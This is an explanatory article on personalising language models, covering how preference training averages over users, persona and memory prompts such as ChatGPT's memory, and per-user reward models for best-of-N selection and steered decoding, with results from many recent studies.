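# Personalising language models: adapting a finished model to a user, or training it to learn the user's preferences

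## The task of fitting a language model to one user

Personalising a language model means adapting its responses to an individual, so that two people who make the same request can get different answers. A language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build assistants on these models, and one model typically serves a very large number of people. Those people disagree about what makes a good answer, and many never say what they want.

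Two users, Ines and Tom, both ask an assistant, "Should I use my savings to pay down my mortgage?" Ines works in accounts and wants a few sentences giving the interest saved, the interest forgone, and the savings rate at which the two cancel out. Tom has just bought his first home and wants a patient, step-by-step explanation. Neither mentions any of this, so the assistant receives identical text from both. An answer that suits one will not suit the other, because Tom would get lost in the short answer and Ines would be irritated by the long one.

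Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give a medical example of the same situation. A physical therapist and a patient both ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, while the patient wants plain guidance. The best response for one hinders the other.

### Hidden preferences, a request and a loss

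*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. In each round, the user has preferences that the system cannot observe, and gives an instruction. The system has an estimate of those preferences and chooses an action, which for an assistant is usually a response. The loss in round t, L(t), is 0 if the action is the one the user's true preferences call for, and 1 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the total loss over T rounds, L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T).

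An estimate of a user's preferences can be incomplete, as it is when Tom first opens the assistant, or out of date. After a year of dealing with his bank, Tom may want the short answer too, a change researchers call preference drift. A system that still relies on the old estimate will then make a confident mistake.

A loss of 0 or 1 fits tasks with one identifiable right action, such as fetching the user's favourite drink. Written answers can be partly right, so Bose and colleagues use a graded score for them. They describe a user's preferences as a list of criteria with a value for each, such as "length: short" and "figures: yes", and score a response by how well it matches the list. In their test problems, each task had 20 to 30 possible criteria, and a user cared about two to four of them on average, so a question picked at random will usually concern something the user has no view on.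 Preferences also vary with the task. For example, the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

### Why ordinary preference training averages over users

The text a model receives is its prompt. The model's response depends on the prompt and on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. After first training a model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

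Much of this later work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response by how much people would prefer it. In the reinforcement learning step, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

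The reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, with nothing about the person who did the rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. The standard statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each response a single utility u and sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))). When raters like Ines and raters like Tom both contribute, no single u describes them all, but the fitting procedure still returns one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this fitted utility ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory equal to the probability that a response wins a comparison, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, so for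 a real dataset it gives the general tendency, not the exact ranking.

Suppose seven in ten raters share Ines's taste and there are only two responses, the short one and the patient one. The short one wins 70 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score, so after reinforcement learning the model gives it to Tom as well. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes ordinary reward modelling as equivalent to majority voting. "Averaging" is a looser description, because the two responses are not blended.

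With more responses to choose from, a compromise that is nobody's first choice can win. Suppose there is a third group of raters who want a bare recommendation with no workings, and the three groups are equal in size. Suppose also that every rater ranks a bland, medium-length answer second and has no preference between the other two. The bland answer then beats each group's favourite two-thirds of the time. Each favourite beats the bland answer one-third of the time and the other favourites half the time, so it wins only four-ninths of its comparisons on average. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports a failure of this kind in experiments, where systems trained on the averaged reward did not accomplish the task by the standards of any user group.

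Comparisons also leave out how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while students who needed the information to see how they could afford college lose a great deal.

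A single reward model does little harm where people agree. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* accepts that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but locates the difficulty in matters such as style. A single reward model can also handle preferences that users state. If a user adds "please explain it slowly" to the prompt, the reward model can score responses for that and the assistant can act on it. Unstated preferences are harder, and Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaMem-v2* that users usually leave their preferences unstated. People mostly treat a chatbot as a tool and reveal their tastes in passing, for example when an email they want polished mentions what they eat.

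### Who supplies the rule, and when the information arrives

Methods for serving Ines and Tom differently vary in two respects that are easy to confuse. One is where the rule for adapting comes from. In post-hoc personalisation, people write the rule in advance and apply it after the model's training is over. For example, a developer might decide that every prompt will begin with a stored description of the user. In learned personalisation, developers train a system on many users and reward it for serving each of them well, so that it learns its own general way of inferring what a person wants.

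The other respect is timing. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates historical data, which exist before a task begins, from interaction data, which the user generates during the task. Either kind of rule can use either kind of data.

| | Information arrives beforehand | Information arrives during interaction |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rule | A persona prompt: every request from Ines carries the line "prefers short answers with figures" | A fixed model that takes notes: Tom complains that an answer went too fast, and a stored note slows down the next one |
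| Training produced the rule | A model trained to read histories: it infers from Ines's old conversations that she likes figures | A model trained to ask and adapt: it finds out how much Tom knows about mortgages before it answers |

A persona prompt works on a frozen model, one whose weights do not change during personalisation. The prompt draws on a stored description of the user, called a user profile. Training a per-user adapter looks very different but belongs in the same category. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) defines an adapter as a small set of additional weights that developers train while the base model stays frozen. In its per-user version, each of the user's past records serves as one training example. Ines and Tom would therefore have adapters with different weights, produced by the same human-written training procedure.

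Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with four billion weights, to read users' histories. They trained it on questions about simulated users, each with a long record of conversations in which most preferences appeared only indirectly. The trained model answered 53 per cent of test questions in line with the user's preferences, against 37 to 48 per cent for leading models of the time.

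To learn to ask questions and adapt to a user, a model needs someone to talk to during training. Developers generally use simulated users, which are language models told to play a person with given preferences. Two methods that use them are RLPA, from *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025), and CURIO, from *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

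A system can learn about a user during use without being trained to do so. PAHF, the note-taking agent of Liang and colleagues, asks questions and stores the answers because its designers set it up that way, and its weights don't change. Even a plain chatbot adapts a little. If Tom replies "what is an overpayment?", his question becomes part of the prompt, and the next answer will probably be simpler. General training on dialogue is enough for this, without training the model to work out what a particular person prefers. Conversely, a model trained on thousands of histories may learn nothing new about Ines during a conversation.

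Systems that use text can also belong to different rows. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn a user's past choices into a written summary of their preferences. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a summary rose with the probability that a separate model, after reading it, gave to the user's actual choice. Any frozen model can use the resulting text profile, but the model that writes it learned how to do so through training.

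### The case that advocates make for each route

One argument for post-hoc methods is that many developers use a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers and accepts only text. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting user information in the prompt works with such a model, while methods that act on its parameters, internal activations or output probabilities need access that the developer typically lacks. *MoF* (Park, 2026) makes the same objection to fine-tuning for each user. Scale is a problem even for developers who own the weights. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as impractical to gather enough data for every user, or to store a separate copy of the model or even an adapter for each. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training-based methods can overfit, learning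 accidental details of one person's record instead of the preferences behind it.

The point about storage is disputed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that adapters can be stored and switched efficiently across millions of users. More importantly, the objection concerns training once per user, while learned personalisation in the sense used here requires training once for everybody and can leave the hosted model unchanged. Park's own system trains small scoring networks on the histories of 100 users, then uses them to select useful items from a new user's history and to choose among the responses that a hosted model proposes.

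Another advantage of text is that people can read it. Liu and colleagues argue that a written profile lets users inspect, edit and control what a system holds about them, and that it can be carried over to another model, whereas a vector or an adapter works only with the model it was made for. Commercial assistants already offer something similar. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, updated as the user chats, which the user can open, correct or delete. However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary shown to users may omit details that the assistant can draw on, and that the sources listed under a response may not include every factor that shaped it.

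Advocates of learned personalisation reply that a description in a prompt does too little. Zhao and colleagues call existing prompt-based and offline methods "inherently static and shallow", because a template inserts only some facts about the user, and the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but cannot easily reshape its underlying reasoning, a claim that still needs measurement. It also treats the two approaches as complementary, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences.

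Their other complaint concerns the cold start, when the system has no history for the user it is serving. Wan and colleagues note that most personalisation methods presuppose data collected in advance, and they want the model to learn about the user during the conversation itself. Bose and colleagues observe that long-standing users can face a cold start too, whenever a new task depends on preferences that their earlier conversations never touched. For example, if Ines has spent a year asking for recipes, the system will have learned little about how she likes her mortgage explained.

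Telling a model to ask questions may not be enough. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which leading models were explicitly instructed to find out what the user wanted. In 29 per cent of attempts, their responses fit the user worse than a generic response did. This supports the view that asking well is a skill, but it doesn't show whether training is the best way to provide it. The criticism that a method is static applies to a persona prompt but not to a frozen model that asks questions and takes notes, since such a model also starts with no information about the user and improves with use. A fair test of learned personalisation would compare a model trained to ask questions with a frozen model of this kind, using users who are new to both.

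## Putting a persona, a profile or past messages in the prompt

The most direct way to serve Ines and Tom differently is to add text about each of them to their own requests. The developer has to collect information about users, choose a format for storing it, decide which parts go into each prompt, and tell the model how to use them.

### Collecting information and choosing its form

Users can supply the information themselves. ChatGPT has a custom instructions field, where Ines could write "I work in accounts. Keep answers short and include figures." According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory may also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. These records contain preferences that users wouldn't think to write down, but a program can misinterpret them. If Tom once asked for a short summary because his train was about to leave, a program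 shouldn't infer that he wants a short explanation of a mortgage.

Suppose the system has a year of Ines's conversations. It can keep them in several forms.

| Form | What the prompt might contain for Ines | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "The user is a woman of 45 who works in accounts" | A few stable facts, in very few words | Whatever distinguishes Ines from other accountants |
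| Written summary | "Prefers short answers with figures; comfortable with interest calculations" | General tendencies, in text she can edit | Exact habits and one-off details |
| Retrieved items | Three old messages in which she asked about loans | Her own words and exact habits | Preferences she showed in unrelated conversations |
| Whole history | Every conversation she has had | Everything on record | Space in the prompt, and the model may overlook the line that matters |

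A persona can also describe a character for the model to adopt, such as "You are a terse financial analyst". This sets the style directly, but someone still has to work out which style suits Ines.

Suppose Ines also reviews restaurants, and gives three stars to meals she enjoyed. A summary might describe her as "a demanding critic", but a model can't infer from that whether her next good meal will get three stars or four. It could infer this from five of her old reviews. However, those reviews take up tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a model processes text), and the developer pays for them with every request.

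Summarising a user's history can lose many of their preferences. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the histories of simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. A second model then checked whether each summary still contained the preference that a test question depended on, and found that it did for only 34 per cent of the questions.

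### Selecting the text and telling the model how to use it

When a user's profile and past messages don't all fit in the prompt, the system has to select from them. It usually does this by retrieval, which ranks stored pieces of text by their similarity to the current request. In one version that Liu and colleagues tested, a program cut each user's profile into overlapping windows of 120 words, ranked them with BM25, a formula that favours texts sharing rare words with the request, and put the top eight into the prompt. Other systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "home loan" can match "mortgage". Both methods can miss a preference that Ines revealed while discussing something else. If she asked for shorter answers during a conversation about recipes, the system may not retrieve that message when she asks about savings, because the two texts are so different.

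A prompt that includes a persona, profile or past messages can tell the model either to play the user or to help the user. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) took the first approach. It built personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, each with 31 attributes, and introduced them with the words "You are role-playing as a consumer with these attributes". Researchers use such prompts to predict people's answers. An assistant needs a different instruction, because a model that played Tom well would share his confusion about mortgages. A suitable one might read: "Use these notes to set the length and level of the answer. Ignore any that are not relevant to the question. If the user asks for something different now, do that."

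Most persona experiments prompt the model to role-play. They therefore show how much a model can infer about a person from a description. A model needs this ability to serve that person, but having it does not guarantee that the model will do so.

### How much a persona explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how well facts about a person predict how that person rates a text. They fitted regressions to ten datasets of ratings for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The facts were mostly demographic, though some datasets also included attitudes or behaviour. These facts explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Differences between the texts explained much more, up to about 70 per cent, and a large part remained unexplained. For comparison, similar facts explained 72 per cent of the variation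 in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

Hu and Collier then asked six large models to predict individual ratings, with and without the persona, using 600 examples from each of four datasets. On the three tasks with a five-point scale, the persona reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, did slightly worse with the persona on both toxicity datasets. Models could make use of personas that were strongly related to the answers. On a set of survey questions where this was the case, a model with 70 billion weights captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. This suggests that performance on most of the rating tasks was limited mainly by how little information the persona contained about the ratings. The regression ignored combinations of attributes, though, so the share of variation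 that personas can explain may be somewhat higher than it estimated.

Later work has given mixed results, and longer personas are not reliably better. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared a model's answers to eight policy questions with those from a Korean survey. Without a persona, the share of the model's answers that matched a given option differed from the human share by an average of 41 percentage points. Demographics alone reduced the gap to 30 points, and a full persona reduced it to 31. On one question, about housing, the full persona widened the gap. In the survey, 53 per cent of people chose a particular option, compared with 49 per cent of the model's answers without a persona and 98 per cent with a full one.

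A persona's content matters more than its length. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), descriptions of a person's values predicted survey answers better than age, gender, education or nationality. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) review an earlier experiment in which giving the model the three past opinions closest to the question worked as well as giving it the person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. For Ines, these results suggest that "wants the figures first" would be more useful in the prompt than her age and job.

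A persona also has to help users whose preferences are far from the average. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that persona prompts scored highest, at about 0.75, on questions where people mostly agreed and for respondents with common patterns of answers. Scores were lower on questions where opinions varied more and for respondents with more unusual patterns. Fröhling and colleagues expect personas to help most on questions where people disagree, because the model's default answer already matches the majority on other questions. Both can be true, because a persona could improve accuracy most where accuracy is still lowest. Developers should therefore compare results with and without the persona for users with uncommon tastes, because a high average score can come entirely from other users.

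### Whether the model uses what the prompt contains

A relevant fact in the prompt may still have no effect on the answer. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, simulated 50 users, each with a favourite service for each of ten kinds of task, such as ordering coffee. For each request the model had to pick a service, usually without the user naming one, and it then learned whether it had picked correctly. After 500 rounds the researchers tested several designs built on the open model Qwen3-30B:

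| What the system used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 24 per cent |
| The user's five most recent successful choices, in the prompt | 27 per cent |
| A full record of successes and attempts, in the prompt | 53 per cent |
| A count of past successes, which decided unless the user named a service | 82.5 per cent |

Each design built up its own record, so the weaker ones had fewer successes to learn from, but that explains only part of the difference. In another condition, the prompt included a statistical program's estimates of the user's preferences. These ranked the right service first in 83 per cent of cases, but the model given them chose correctly only 34 per cent of the time. The differences were smaller when simulated users had less regular habits, with the full record giving 33 per cent and the count 42 per cent. For repetitive choices between known options, a developer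 would do better to use a few lines of ordinary code to make the choice and the model only to interpret the request.

Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness with written profiles. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with three kinds of profile for each PersonaMem-v2 user. The model had to choose among four responses, so guessing would score 25 per cent. It scored 26 per cent with a compact persona and 32 per cent with a summary of the whole chat history. It scored only 33 per cent with the structured record from which the benchmark's makers had generated the user, even though that record often states the relevant preference outright. A stronger model would probably use the same record better, since on a related set of questions DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 57 per cent with full profiles, compared with 45 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

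Preferences that users state plainly are easier, but assistants still miss many of them in later conversations. For example, OpenAI tests whether someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when asking about meals. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, ChatGPT's score for following preferences on the company's internal tests rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026. That may be good enough for matters of taste, but for a food allergy it is safer to repeat the information in the request.

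### Summaries against past examples

Studies differ on whether summaries of a user work better than raw history. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried several prompting methods and had a language model score how well each response fitted the user's profile, on a ten-point scale. Requests without personalisation scored 5.41. Adding the conversation history raised the score to 6.94, adding a few examples of the user's preferences raised it to 6.86, and rewriting the request from a persona raised it to 6.22. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, by contrast, text descriptions did substantially better than past survey answers supplied as examples.

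The kind of task probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Answers to a survey about values depend on a person's general outlook, which a description can express. Star ratings depend on how the person uses the scale, and the MUSE evaluation found that retrieved examples were better than summaries for predicting them. Retrieval can also remove useful context. When Liu and colleagues replaced a full written profile with its eight best-matching passages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, and from 47 to 36 per cent for professional emails written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The experiment retrieved parts of a summary, so it does not show how well raw messages would have worked.

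A reasonable design is to include a short summary in every prompt and add raw examples for tasks that depend on exact habits. Tom would then get the patient explanations he wants in every conversation, and when drafting his reviews, the model would also have examples of how he awards stars.

### Improving the text automatically

A general profile contains much that a given task does not need. A developer could write a rule for shortening it, such as "for emails, keep the user's tone and greetings and drop their taste in music", but would then have to write one for every task. AlignX-Ada, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, has a language model write these rules:

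1. The system starts from a general instruction to shorten a profile.
2. A model applies this rule to the profiles of 20 example users, and a second model uses the shortened profiles to answer their test questions.
3. A program records which answers were right, and which became better or worse than with the full profile.
4. A third model reads this record and revises the rule.
5. After five revisions, the system keeps the version that worked best on a separate set of users.

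All the models stay frozen, and only the text of the rule changes. The rule for personal emails, for instance, includes the names of regular recipients, the tone the user takes with each, and a warning not to confuse the user's preferences with those of relatives.

The researchers tested the rules on new users, across 13 tasks and three answering models. Scores rose in 33 of the 39 combinations, and the average gain across all 39 was 3.8 points, while the profiles shrank to 23 per cent of their length. Part of this gain may come from the test's design, because each profile merged the histories of two users from different datasets, which added irrelevant material for the rules to remove. On the original datasets, the average gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points. The method also needs enough feedback. With five examples per round instead of 20, the rules slightly lowered the average score. A rule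 can also only select from what the summary contains. AlignX-Ada kept 83 per cent of the relevant preferences in the profile, but two-thirds of the preferences needed for the questions had never been in it.

PPOpt, from Ma and colleagues, changes the request itself. A trained model reads a user's earlier conversations, writes a description of the user, and rewrites the new request to fit that description before it goes to the frozen assistant. Tom's question might become: "Should I use my savings to pay down my mortgage? I'm a first-time buyer, so please go step by step and explain terms such as overpayment."

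To train the rewriter, Ma and colleagues generated more than 10,000 conversations with about 2,000 simulated personas, adding typing errors and contradictions and leaving out details. They first trained the rewriter to imitate examples from GPT-5.2, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a description that matched the true persona and one for a rewritten request that produced a better response than the original. Without the first reward, results were inconsistent, and some rewriters did worse.

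PPOpt raised the personalisation score from 5.41 to 7.20, while the task-completion score fell from 8.48 to 8.26. Simply putting the history in the prompt raised personalisation to 6.94, about 85 per cent of the improvement, but lowered task completion further, to 7.89. Training therefore helped mainly by reducing the drop in task completion. Language models served as judges in both training and the test, so some of the gain may reflect traits that such judges score highly. In a test with real-world conversations, personalisation rose from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35, and task completion barely changed.

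Both systems involve learned personalisation under the definitions used here, because they derive their rules from many users' data. Neither asks the user anything. They improve the information a frozen model receives about users who already have records, but do little for new users who have none.

### Memory in ChatGPT

The main advantages of putting text in the prompt are still that it works on any model and that users can read and correct it. PPOpt's rewriters, for example, improved personalisation for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. If Tom's profile still lists him as a first-time buyer after he has moved house twice, he can correct it himself.

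Claude and ChatGPT both store text of this kind. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version has changed since 2024. In April 2024 ChatGPT gained saved memories, a list of notes that it wrote during conversations, mostly when a user gave a clear cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". ChatGPT missed much of what users mentioned in passing, and old notes stayed on the list. A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and selects what to remember without needing a request.

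In June 2026 the company began replacing this combination with a new version of dreaming that updates the whole memory automatically. A summary page lets users correct statements, add information and say which topics ChatGPT should raise. Neowin reports that, on OpenAI's tests, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9 per cent with the 2025 system to 82.8 per cent with the 2026 one. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which allowed it to plan a wider release.

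OpenAI explains that "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. To remove a fact entirely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copy in files or connected apps. Complete removal matters for privacy as well as accuracy.

The redesigned memory also covers more but is less exact. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. Someone who has stored a precise rule, such as a format for invoices, needs its wording kept, and an automatically rewritten summary may change it. Users can still return to the older list where ChatGPT offers that option. They can also put such rules in custom instructions, which they write themselves.

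### How it goes wrong

A coarse persona can lead a model to stereotype. In the AlignX-Ada study, one simulated user's full profile describes a church history lecturer of Japanese descent who sings in a parish choir and loves Bach. When she asked for something calming to listen to after a long day, the model using this profile chose a response about Japanese flute and zither music. With a shortened profile that grouped her musical tastes, it chose one about Bach and Gregorian chant. The model appears to have given her ancestry more weight than her musical tastes when it used the full profile.

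Stereotyping is hard to spot in a single answer, because each one can look thoughtful. A tester can detect it by changing one attribute, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether answers to unrelated questions change too. The tester has to be careful about how the prompt signals that attribute. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that a first name meant to indicate gender can also suggest age or race, and holds those constant in its own tests. Another sign of stereotyping is too much agreement across many users. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, every persona gave the same answer to a question about work and family on which 61 per cent of real respondents agreed.

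Outdated facts lead to answers that are specific but wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a takeaway that is still open. The assistant draws on a memory of an old trip, works out that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore, and lists restaurants there, although the user is back home in California. Outdated notes can also conflict with newer ones. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* mentions this problem with the old saved memories. Dates help keep notes current. OpenAI's new system is meant to change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and Neowin reports that it scored 75.1 per cent on questions where time matters, up from 52.2. Tastes are harder to keep current than trips because no date marks when Tom stops needing the long explanation.

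Irrelevant details in the prompt can lower the quality of an answer or clutter it. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a name or a favourite colour to a persona reduced accuracy on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points. In conversation, an assistant may keep mentioning what it knows about the user. In one of OpenAI's own examples of good memory, a travel plan for a user who likes strong air conditioning mentions this preference in its introduction, daily schedule, hotel advice and closing question. Some users will find that attentive and others tiresome. ChatGPT users can ask the same question in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off to see whether the plainer answer is better.

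## Steering or fine-tuning a finished model for each user

The experiments with written profiles showed that text about Tom in the prompt may have little effect on the answer. A developer can also generate several answers and keep the one that suits Tom, shift the probability of each word as the model writes, or change the model's weights.

### Choosing among several answers

The simplest of these methods is best-of-N sampling:

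1. The model writes N answers to the same request, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A personal reward model, trained on the user's past choices or writing, scores each answer.
3. The system shows the user the answer with the highest score.

The system returns the answer x that maximises r(u, q, x), the reward model's score for user u and request q. If four drafts of the mortgage answer score 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 for Tom, he sees the second. Ines's reward model scores the same drafts differently, so she may see the first.

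Choosing among a model's answers only works if at least one of them suits the user. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested this on nine datasets of tasks such as writing headlines and explaining recommendations, where they had the text each user really wrote. A model with seven billion weights produced 64 candidates per task. When the researchers picked the candidate that overlapped most with the user's own text, results kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64. A real system doesn't have the user's text in advance, but the test shows how much there is to gain from choosing well. General reward models mostly failed to select the suitable candidates. The best of the four tested captured at most 23 per cent of the possible gain, and less than 12 per cent on eight of the nine datasets.

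Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, give an approximate formula for the quality of the chosen answer:

U(N) ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here μ is the average quality of the candidates for this user, σ is how much their quality varies, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the user's true preferences. Going from 4 candidates to 64 raises √(ln N) from 1.18 to 2.04, so generating sixteen times as many candidates less than doubles the gain. The correlation matters more, because extra candidates don't help if ρ is zero, and they lower the expected quality of the chosen response if ρ is negative.

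### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Zhang and He tried two ordinary kinds of reward model on five writing tasks: a single model trained on everybody's data, and a separate model for each user. Both often failed to improve as the number of candidates grew, for different reasons.

The shared model often gave higher scores to worse candidates. On titles for academic papers, its scores were negatively correlated with true quality for 46 per cent of requests, and overall it did no better than random choice. The separate models had higher correlations on average, but some gave almost the same score to every candidate. This happened for a quarter of users on the product review task. On headlines, it happened mostly for users whose training candidates were all about equally good, which left the model little to learn from.

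Zhang and He's fix is to have each personal reward model predict two numbers for a candidate, an expected score m and a variance v that expresses its uncertainty. For a candidate whose true score is y, training minimises

½ log v + (y − m)² / 2v

When an example is hard to predict, the model can raise v, which reduces that example's influence on m. The first term penalises large values of v, so the model can't treat every example as uncertain. A second part of the training teaches the model to tell the good candidates apart. The system then selects by m alone, because using v at that stage did not help.

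Averaged over the five tasks, the share of collapsed users fell from 15 per cent to zero, and the share of requests with reversed scores fell from 25 to 6 per cent. The difference was large for headlines when the prompt already contained a persona and retrieved examples:

| How the system chose among 30 headlines | Overlap with the user's own headline |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.376 |
| Shared reward model | 0.316 |
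| Personal reward model, ordinary training | 0.460 |
| Personal reward model with variance | 0.531 |
| Best possible choice | 0.594 |

A small general language model could not replace a trained reward model. Zhang and He gave the model a description of the user and had it compare headlines in pairs. It agreed with the true ranking 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

The fix needs a lot of data about each person. The experiments used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task. In one test on headlines, choosing among 30 candidates scored 0.179 when the reward models were trained on full histories. With a tenth of the data, the score fell to 0.130, barely above the 0.128 or so for a random choice. The scores also measure only how closely the output resembles the user's own writing, which is useful when an assistant drafts Ines's emails but not when it explains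 a mortgage to her.

### How well reward models predict individual taste

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. It used 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. A reward model passed if it scored the first answer higher, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The best performer, Gemini 3 Flash itself, scored between 72 and 76 per cent in the three subject areas.

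Even that figure overstates how well it captured individual preferences. By default the reward models received no information about the user, so they could rely only on the question and on what people generally like. The researchers intended the two answers to be equally good in other respects, but human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0. The models may therefore have made some correct choices by picking the answer that was better overall.

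Adding the user's raw history to the reward models' input lowered their accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no user information. Reward models, like assistants, can evidently have trouble applying a long history to a new question.

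A high score on the benchmark is only weak evidence that a reward model will improve an assistant's answers. The researchers used each of six reward models to choose among 16 candidate answers, then compared the models' ranking by results with their ranking on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.26, or 0.37 when they used the reward models for reinforcement learning instead. Two earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

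### Steering each word

Best-of-N pays for many complete answers and discards all but one. Steered decoding writes a single answer and adjusts it along the way. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system takes the most probable ones and adds a user-specific reward to each:

score(v) = log π(v) + λ · r(u, v)

Here π(v) is the frozen model's probability for token v, r(u, v) is the reward for user u, and λ is the weight on the reward. The system writes the token with the highest score and repeats.

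Suppose the model is answering Tom and has written "You could make an". With λ = 1, the calculation might be as follows, treating each word as one token:

| Next word | Probability | Log probability | Tom's reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overpayment | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| extra | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| early | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.5 | −1.80 |

Without steering, the model would output "overpayment", a term Tom doesn't know. With it, the system outputs "extra" and can then continue with "payment". If λ were 0.5, "extra" would score −0.70 and "overpayment" would still score higher. Setting λ too high causes other problems. In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that helpfulness and harmlessness scores eventually fell as they increased the corresponding weight.

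PAD is an early example of steering for individual preferences. Its reward model turns a description of the user's preferences into a list of weights, and each candidate token into a list of features. A token's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Only the weights depend on the user's preferences, so one reward model can serve many users, including those whose preferences it wasn't trained on.

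Chen and colleagues tested PAD on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated PAD's answers better than the base model's in 84 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 80 per cent on another. Stating the preference in the prompt achieved 78 and 75 per cent. PAD's advantage over prompting is therefore modest, and these qualities are much broader than one person's tastes. PAD also took two to three times as long to generate text and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

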